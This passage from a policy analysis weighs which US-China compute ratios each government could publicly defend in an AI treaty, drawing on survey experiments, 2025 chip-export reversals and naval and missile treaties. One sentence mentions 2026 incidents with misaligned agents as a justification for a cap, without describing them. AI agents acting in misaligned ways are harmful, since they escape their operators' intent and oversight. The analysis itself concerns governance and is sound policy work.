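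| Experiment | Participants | Broken commitment | Effect compared with a consistent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomz | American adults | Threat to send troops | Disapproval up 16 points |
| Levy and colleagues | 2,226 Americans, 2014 | Threat to send troops | Approval down 22 points; up 14 with new information |
| Levy and colleagues | The same survey | Promise to stay out | Approval down 12 points; no clear change with new information |
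| Good Authority | 1,991 Americans, 2017 | Threat to intervene | Approval down; no loss with new intelligence |
| Li and Chen | 3,261 Chinese, 2014 | Threat to send troops | Disapproval up 12 points |
| Li and Chen | 2,114 Chinese, 2015 | Promise to join UN peacekeeping | Disapproval up 9 points on average |

The Chinese samples came from an opt-in online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the national population. Fear does not seem to have stopped respondents from criticising the government, since about 41% disapproved of its conduct in the 2014 survey.

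### Which explanations work

Two other experiments, reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019), tested how Chinese citizens react to what their government says in territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical case, and the other first reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but vague tough talk raised approval even when the government then did nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, and when it recalled injustices China had suffered at foreign hands.

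Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* (2018) used a 2015 survey about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Chinese leaders seemed able to back down more easily if they used economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, accepted UN mediation, or stressed the economic cost of war. American military threats may have the opposite effect and make the public more hostile.

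Several of these justifications would suit a compute cap. Beijing already appeals to China's peaceful identity when it says it will not join an AI arms race, and it could present a temporary cap as patience before later success. An American president could cite the 2026 incidents with misaligned agents as new information, ideally with support from intelligence and defence officials.

The explanation that works best for one government at home can make an agreement harder for the other to accept, though. UN mediation would help Xi at home, but the Trump administration has spent more than a year attacking a UN role in AI. If a US president told Americans that the cap locked in their dominance, it would be harder for Xi to sign. Trager found in *A Preference for War* that belligerent talk from a foreign leader makes a compromise look like an imposition, which pushes leaders at home towards war.

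This research may not apply well to compute, because nearly all of it concerns invasions and military threats. People have strong feelings about war, but most have probably never heard of a compute ratio. Making an agreement also differs from backing down, because each side gets something. The peacekeeping experiment is closer because it involves a promise about an international undertaking, but it tests what happens when a government breaks an agreement, not when it makes one that conflicts with its slogans. Trager's work is also closer, because it deals with dividing a disputed good. In that work, a leader's popularity is sometimes highest at a 50-50 split, which suggests that people judge the division itself as well as the leader's consistency.

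Critics who have looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 have found very few clear cases, partly because leaders avoid making threats so specific that they couldn't back down. Both governments' AI policies seem similarly imprecise. Neither "dominance" nor "equal rights" has a numerical target, so the public would have trouble telling when a leader had abandoned either. The audience for a compute agreement would mostly be smaller and better informed, including members of Congress, security officials, chip companies and, in China, senior party figures.

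### Washington's reversals on chips

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 export controls barred it from selling its better ones there. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia told investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In this case, the government pursued dominance by denying technology to a rival.

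In July Nvidia announced that it would get licences to sell its H20 chip to China after all. Lutnick said that China would be buying only America's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. The administration now took dominance to mean selling chips to customers while keeping better ones than they had. Lutnick also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Trump called the H20 obsolete and said the government would take 15% of the revenue from sales to China.

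When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December, he said they would support American jobs and give the US government 25% of the revenue, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. An H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of an H20, which the administration had blocked eight months earlier. The administration's official goal remained dominance throughout.

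Selling old chips while keeping the best ones at home is a recognisable policy, and so is using sales to slow down Huawei. But some version of dominance could justify almost any chip sale. The goal influenced how officials described each decision much more than it limited what they could decide.

Trump did face opposition in Congress. Moolenaar wrote his letter six weeks after the July reversal and introduced the stricter SCALE Act after the H200 rule. If passed, the bill would reduce the president's freedom to reinterpret the goal, a more practical penalty than a fall in the polls.

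These reversals are weaker evidence about a compute cap than they first appear. The two that loosened the rules let Nvidia, which had lobbied for them, sell more. A cap would probably reduce chipmakers' sales and stop American AI companies from expanding as they wished, so many of the same businesses would oppose it. Export licences are also easy to withdraw. If a president submitted a compute agreement to the Senate as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, and they would have months to question whether it was consistent with the goal of dominance.

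### How Beijing turned down the chips

Beijing, which had spent years condemning American chip restrictions, also changed course, but less openly. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking technology. The concern had some basis, since the White House had recommended exploring location checks in its AI Action Plan eight days earlier. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

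Both positions appeared in September. On the 13th, China's Commerce Ministry opened an investigation into whether American chip restrictions discriminated against China. Four days later, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for them. Officials gave much of this guidance privately, so Beijing never had to defend a published ban.

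Beijing's two justifications were security and self-reliance. Neither contradicts its equal-rights language, since a country with the right to buy chips can still choose not to. The security justification is more awkward, because Washington also cites security to defend its own controls.

China's refusal of the H200s is more informative than the speeches because it meant giving up computing power. Buying all the H200s that the January 2026 rule might have allowed would have cut the US-to-China compute ratio from about 8:1 to 5.6:1. Beijing was evidently willing to accept a wider gap for a while in exchange for a stronger chip industry later.

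China might still refuse to sign a treaty with the same ratio. A country that declines to buy chips can change its mind next month and keeps the right to catch up, but a cap would take that right away, at least for as long as the agreement lasted. A cap that limited China's chip production as well as its holdings would also restrict the industry that Beijing gave up compute to protect.

### From rejecting global governance to a dialogue

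Unlike Washington's earlier reversals, its agreement in September 2026 to hold regular AI talks with China is consistent with the position Kratsios set out in 2025. He rejected control by international bodies but did not rule out deals between governments, and the talks have no power to bind anyone.

The talks fit less well with his broader rejection of global governance in February 2026, though talks between two countries do not amount to global governance. The administration had changed its policy by discussing AI risks regularly with its main rival, but it still rejected global governance in principle. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is a bigger obstacle to a compute cap, because he objected to their effect on the American lead, not to who would be in charge.

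### Public positions and private minimums

In 2025, the US position on chip exports sounded stricter than it was, and China sounded more eager for American hardware than it was. In April, an observer could reasonably have concluded that Washington would not let China have Nvidia's H20 chip. By the end of the year, Washington had agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. From Beijing's complaints about export controls, an observer could also have expected China to buy every chip it could get, but it did not.

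Declared positions are still useful to a negotiator. They contain explanations a leader could give for a reversal, such as better models, foreign customers, shared risks or a refusal to join an arms race. They also show roughly how politically difficult a reversal would be. An exact number is harder to abandon than a slogan, and a law is harder still. If Congress enacted the SCALE Act's 5% limit, a president could not easily license chips to fill a larger Chinese allowance, even with a good explanation.

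A government's public position may not reveal the least it would accept in private. Two US presidents could promise dominance in the same words, even if one would accept a 3:1 advantage if doing so seriously reduced the risk of an AI disaster, and the other would refuse anything below 6:1. The more flexible president would hide that flexibility to avoid getting a worse deal. Beijing could learn more by offering 3:1, but even the flexible president might refuse at first in the hope of getting 4:1.

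## Which compute ratios could each government defend in public?

Neither government seems to have published a compute ratio that it would accept. American officials claim first place, and Bessent said in September that he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Claiming first place doesn't specify a ratio, since a country could be first at 7:1 or at 1.1:1. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI contains no numbers, and neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

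Matching a ratio to a government's words therefore takes some inference. A formula is easy to defend if officials can justify it in phrases they already use, harder if they must choose one meaning of those phrases and drop the others, and very hard if they must contradict them. By this test, Washington could most easily defend a freeze at today's ratio, and Beijing a single limit on the size of training runs, which would leave the national totals as they are. The formulas for dividing compute that both governments could probably defend would give the United States a much smaller lead than it has now.

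### A freeze at today's ratio

Under a freeze, each country keeps the compute it has on an agreed date and adds no more. The baseline is 72 units for the United States and 10 for China, so the ratio stays at 7.2:1. An American president could say that this meets the goal in Trump's January 2025 order to "sustain" US dominance. Opponents would quote the next verb in the order, "enhance", because a freeze would stop the lead from growing. They could also cite Moolenaar's proposal for a 10:1 lead.

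Under a freeze, the United States would give up far more growth in compute than China would. If compute in both countries kept growing at the recent world rate of 3.3 times a year, the United States would add 166 units in the next year and China would add 23. American companies that have planned data centres around that growth would probably oppose a freeze more strongly than people concerned about the wording of an executive order.

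Beijing could defend a short freeze by citing its pledge not to join an AI arms race. A permanent freeze would be much harder to defend, because it would preserve whatever part of the gap came from American export controls. It would also look like the "unilateral absolute advantage" that Wang Yi has said is unfair. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal.

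The date of a freeze matters as much as the principle. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, which is a slightly different ratio from the baseline. If Washington makes deals with Beijing and routes Chinese rentals through American cloud companies, Rhodium expects the ratio to peak at 7:1 in 2027, then fall to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030, depending on how well Chinese chipmakers do. If Washington enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences, Rhodium expects 12:1 in 2027 and then 17:1 or 5:1 in 2030. A freeze in 2030 could fix the ratio anywhere from 3:1 to 17:1, so each government would have a reason to stall or hurry, depending on its own forecast.

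Chinese sources also count today's ratio differently. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that the United States had 46% of the world's computing capacity and China had 21%, according to Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. That is a ratio of 2.2:1, though the figures apparently cover all kinds of computing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave China 39% of "intelligent" computing capacity and the United States 31%, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). By that count, a freeze would preserve a small Chinese lead.

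The two governments could in principle sign the same freeze and cite different compute ratios at home. This would make the freeze easier to defend at first, but they could hardly maintain both accounts if inspectors counted the chips.

### Equal percentage cuts

If each country removes the same fraction of its compute, the ratio does not change. For example, if both cut their compute in half, the United States goes from 72 units to 36 and China goes from 10 to 5, so the ratio is still 7.2:1.

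The cut would shrink the absolute gap from 62 units to 31 but leave the ratio unchanged. Whether an American president could defend it depends on which of these two measures people care about. If dominance means a ratio, the United States keeps its full lead. But it would have switched off 36 units to China's 5, and a critic in Congress could say that it gave up seven chips for every Chinese one.

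Equal percentage cuts are reciprocal, a word both governments like, but they fit badly with Beijing's position on nuclear weapons, which is that the largest holders should cut first. Under that approach, if the United States halved its compute and China kept all 10 units, the ratio would be 3.6:1. China would also feel an equal cut sooner. On the estimates for the end of 2025, halving both stocks would leave China with 1 million H100-equivalents to serve 1.4 billion people and the United States with 8 million.

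### Parity

The two governments could reach 1:1 in several ways. If they kept their combined total of 82 units, each would have 41, so the United States would give up 43% of its compute and China's would roughly quadruple. Alternatively, the United States could cut its compute by 86% to match China's 10 units, or China could add 62 units to match the United States' 72.

Beijing could defend parity by quoting Wang's definition of reciprocity, in which neither country ranks above the other. It would have difficulty justifying parity to the rest of the world, because the 2023 Initiative gives equal rights to all countries, not only the two largest. Parity would contradict Washington's policy of denying compute to adversaries, so a president would have to rely on the other meanings of dominance, better models and wider sales.

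There is also a security objection to parity, which is that the United States would need a large lead to be protected if China cheated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for.

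Suppose China secretly held a million H100-equivalents. If the declared totals were 16 million for the United States and 2 million for China, the true ratio would be 5.3:1 instead of 8:1, and the United States would still be far ahead. If each country had declared 9 million, China would be ahead by 10 to 9. The same number of hidden chips matters much more when the declared totals are close. Chinese officials could raise the same concern about chips hidden in the United States, which has many more places to put them.

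### Shares by population and by GDP

China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so dividing compute by population would give a US-to-China ratio of about 1:4. The United States would keep 16 of their combined 82 units, and China would get 66. No American official could reconcile this split with any of the four meanings of dominance, except perhaps by claiming that American models needed only a quarter of the compute.

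The population formula has some appeal for Beijing, which has long used per-person figures in climate negotiations. Beijing could also present it as an equal right for people instead of states. But the Initiative gives countries the same rights whatever their size, while this formula allocates compute by population alone. If every country used it, India would get about 18% of the world's compute, slightly more than China's 17%, and the United States would get about 4%.

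Dividing compute by GDP sounds more moderate, but the result depends on how economists compare the two economies. In 2025 American output was about $30 trillion and Chinese output about $19 trillion at market exchange rates, a US-to-China ratio of 1.6:1. Adjusting for lower prices in China raises Chinese output to about $41 trillion and changes the ratio to 1:1.4. The International Monetary Fund blends the two measures in the formula that guides its members' voting shares, with 60% of the weight on market rates. The same blend would give a compute ratio of about 1.1:1.

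Xi has argued since 2016 that economic governance should reflect the new realities of the world economy, and Beijing could use that argument to defend dividing compute in proportion to GDP. It would have to explain why a right that is supposed to apply regardless of a country's strength should depend on the size of its economy. Washington could defend a 1.6:1 ratio only by defining dominance very loosely, as some kind of lead. The two sides would also need to agree on which year's GDP figures to use. If AI raises output, a country with more compute grows faster and receives a larger share at the next review, which raises its output again.

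### Counting blocs of allies

A treaty could cap groups of countries instead. If the European Union has about 5% of the world's compute, the United States and the EU together have 77 units to China's 10, or 7.7:1. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will have 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. That leaves 69% for the United States, so the ratio of US to Chinese compute would be 4.6:1, or 4.9:1 if Europe counts on the American side.

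American documents support counting compute by bloc. The AI Action Plan calls for "the United States and its allies" to win together, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match China's scale. Counting by bloc also makes the American position sound stronger than it is. Suppose a treaty allows the United States and the EU combined five times as much compute as China. If China has 10 units, they may have 50. If the EU keeps its 5, the United States has 45, so a president could announce a 5:1 lead when the United States alone had 4.5:1.

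Beijing would probably reject counting allies' compute under the American cap, because it opposes "exclusive groups" in AI and a treaty list of American allies is a clear example of one. But it might prefer a cap that covered the allies to one that let the United States move its chips to Ireland or Japan. The allies could be the bigger obstacle, since France, for example, would have to accept that its data centres used up an American quota. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia depend on American chips but belong to China's new AI organisation.

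Membership could also depend on meeting a standard instead of belonging to an alliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. China could in theory qualify for these imports, but not for the second part of the plan, in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together.

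### One ceiling for every training run

A per-run ceiling avoids the question of national shares, since it limits only the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train one model. In a similar 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. The treaty did not limit how many weapons either could own.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of an AI treaty. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its articles on training and chips set no national shares. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve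 runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in writing before they started. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared this draft with seven other proposals in July 2026. Four of the eight set no thresholds because they deal mainly with verification. The four that do are this draft and the proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, which suggests little agreement about where danger begins. The comparison lists no national shares for any of the eight.

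The equal ceiling on run size leaves the two countries' total compute as unequal as before. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a run of that size uses about 32 chip-years. The table shows how many maximum-size runs each country could complete in a year if it used all its chips for training, based on 16 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China.

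| Ceiling on one run, in operations | Proposed by | United States, runs a year | China, runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 500,000 | 62,500 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 50,000 | 6,250 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 500 | about 60 |

The ratio is always 8:1, but the advantage is worth much less under a low ceiling on training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, both countries could train far more models than they needed, and neither could train a larger one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, used about three times that much. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. An American president would have to define dominance in market terms and argue that the country could still achieve it by running models for more customers.

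At 10^27 the inequality matters more, because China has fewer sites that could carry out such a run. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect the Horinger site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. With 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Horinger would need about 200 days for a run that took Colossus 2 two weeks. A 10^27 ceiling would therefore permit China runs that it mostly could not carry out. Miotti and Aguirre would partly correct this by also limiting a cluster's speed to that of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively.

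The formula fits Beijing's public statements best because it applies the same rule to every country. Chinese officials would still ask whether American chip controls would continue. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would largely end those controls for members, since it presumes approval for AI chip sales between them. Sales of chipmaking machines would need consent from both Washington and Beijing, so the United States could keep blocking them, but it would have to abandon its policy of denying China advanced compute. Each country's inspectors could also veto the other's medium-sized training runs. The Trump administration would find this very hard to reconcile with its objection to centralised control, even though the agreement would depend mainly on two governments.

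A per-run ceiling also leaves much compute free for other work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worry that companies would use it to run AI research assistants that find better algorithms, which would make better assistants. They suggest capping the total compute in data centres to weaken this loop, but governments would then have to return to the question of each country's share.

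*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past innovations had needed and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is a problem for every formula, because a treaty can fix the ratio of chips for ten years while the ratio of what the two countries can do with them changes a lot.

Some designs leave compute unequal but compensate the weaker country in other ways. One scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the United States holding about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatening war over American progress. The United States agrees to slow down, and most of the monitoring takes place on American soil. China might also get access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Aarne and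 Petrie consider giving each side the power to switch off much of the other's compute, so that a lagging country could bargain for a slowdown or for technology. A Chinese leader could defend a low share of compute more easily if China got this power or a supply of good models in return. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international compute proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation, and as dependent on chip-level tools that are not ready.

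### A schedule that begins with a lead and ends at parity

If Washington needs a lead and Beijing needs equality, a treaty could promise them at different times. The ratio would follow a fixed schedule:

r(t) = r0^(1 − t/T)

Here r0 is the ratio at the start, T is the length of the schedule in years, and t is the number of years that have passed. The exponent falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so the ratio falls from r0 to 1, which is parity. It falls by the same percentage every year. If the ratio starts at 5:1 and the schedule lasts ten years, the annual fall is about 15%, and the ratio at year five is the square root of 5, or about 2.2:1.

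| Year | Starting from 5:1 | Starting from 7.2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0:1 | 7.2:1 |
| 2 | 3.6:1 | 4.9:1 |
| 4 | 2.6:1 | 3.3:1 |
| 5 | 2.2:1 | 2.7:1 |
| 8 | 1.4:1 | 1.5:1 |
| 10 | 1:1 | 1:1 |

The schedule sets only the ratio, so the two governments would also have to agree on a total. Suppose the United States stayed at 16 million H100-equivalents and China started at 3.2 million. China could then add about 560,000 in the first year and 2.4 million in the tenth. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000, so China could follow the early part of the schedule mostly with its own chips, although many of those depend on foreign memory. If the treaty let American compute grow by half each year, China would need 2.4 million in the first year and would have to buy most of them from the United States.

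A US president could truthfully say that the United States would stay ahead until the last day of the treaty. The ratio would average about 2.5:1 over the ten years, and a president who signed at the start of a four-year term would leave office with a lead of 2.6:1. Beijing could say that China had accepted a temporary gap in exchange for equality, and that the schedule narrowed the disparities between countries, as its 2024 UN resolution had called for.

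This works only if each public listens only to its own government, but both would have the same text. Opponents in Washington would read out the final line of the schedule on the day of signing. Trump's order calls for sustaining and enhancing dominance, and a treaty that reduced the lead every year would do neither. A president also could not present parity as an unintended result of Chinese growth, because the United States would have promised to bring it about. The SCALE Act describes parity as an outcome US policy should prevent. Because the commitment would specify a number and a date, the public could also easily recognise a reversal.

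Critics would also have a reasonable strategic argument. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the only responsible course is to widen the gap in AI capabilities through tighter export controls, which would give Washington more leverage in later talks. On this view, a schedule that narrows the gap would give up that leverage before those talks.

Beijing would worry most that the United States would get its lead in the early years, while China would get equality only at the end. If AI systems soon begin to design their successors, the first three years could matter more than the last seven. China would also depend on the United States to stay in the treaty after losing most of its advantage. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, by invoking a clause on extraordinary events. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements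 to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a similar clause for an AI treaty, with four months' notice.

A shorter treaty would be easier for Washington to defend. Finke suggests a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, mainly to give the parties time to agree on when AI development would be safe enough to resume. On the schedule that starts at 5:1, the ratio would fall to 2.2:1 after five years and 1.6:1 after the extension, so no president would have to promise parity. Beijing would have to accept a narrowing gap with no guarantee that it would close. It could probably still call the treaty fair, but would have a harder time calling the result equal.

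### Warships in 1922 and missiles in 1972

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the ratio of large-warship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan at 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and accepted 60%, partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators and knew how low they would go.

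The 5:3 ratio was public, and many Japanese naval officers resented it as a mark of inferiority. In 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. That ratio, about 1.7:1, was much closer to equality than any in the American proposals on chips. The comparison is imperfect because Japan's leaders had other reasons to want a larger fleet, but it suggests that Beijing would rather sign a rule that implies a ratio than a treaty that states "5:1".

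In 1972 an interim agreement froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States was not weaker overall, because it had more bombers and more missiles with several warheads. Congress approved the agreement but asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American forces to levels inferior to the Soviet Union's. In 1974 the two countries' leaders agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each.

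In 1972 Congress focused on the number of missiles and gave less weight to the American advantages that offset it. A president who defended a lower compute ratio by pointing to better American models should expect Congress to respond the same way. Still, Congress asked only that the United States not be inferior, and parity met that standard. Defenders of a 1:1 ratio could cite this precedent, but an important difference is that the Soviet Union had already built its missiles, while China does not yet have the chips.

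### The formulas compared

The judgements in the table are inferences from official texts, since neither government has publicly accepted or rejected these formulas. "As stated" means officials could defend the formula in words they already use. "With reinterpretation" means they would have to interpret those words to fit the formula.

| Formula | US:China ratio | United States | China | Strongest objection to the judgement |
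|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's level | 7.2:1 | As stated | In conflict | Beijing could accept a short freeze as a safety measure |
| Equal percentage cuts | 7.2:1 | With reinterpretation | In conflict | Equal percentages are reciprocal, and Beijing asks for reciprocity |
| Parity | 1:1 | In conflict | With reinterpretation | American officials often use dominance to mean better models or more customers |
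| Shares by population | About 1:4 | In conflict | With reinterpretation | The 2023 Initiative says that a country's size should not matter, so this may conflict for China too |
| Shares by GDP at market rates | About 1.6:1 | With reinterpretation | With reinterpretation | A lead this small is hardly "unchallenged" |
| Blocs, counting the EU with the United States | 7.7:1 | As stated | In conflict | Beijing might welcome limits on American allies |
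| One ceiling for every training run | None set; totals stay at 7.2:1 | With reinterpretation | As stated | A low ceiling would end the American lead in the largest models, which may conflict with dominance |
| Ten-year schedule to parity | 5:1 falling to 1:1 | In conflict | As stated | The United States would be ahead until the final day |
| The same schedule, ending after five years | 5:1 falling to 2.2:1 | With reinterpretation | With reinterpretation | Washington would be shrinking its own lead, and Beijing would have no promise of equality |
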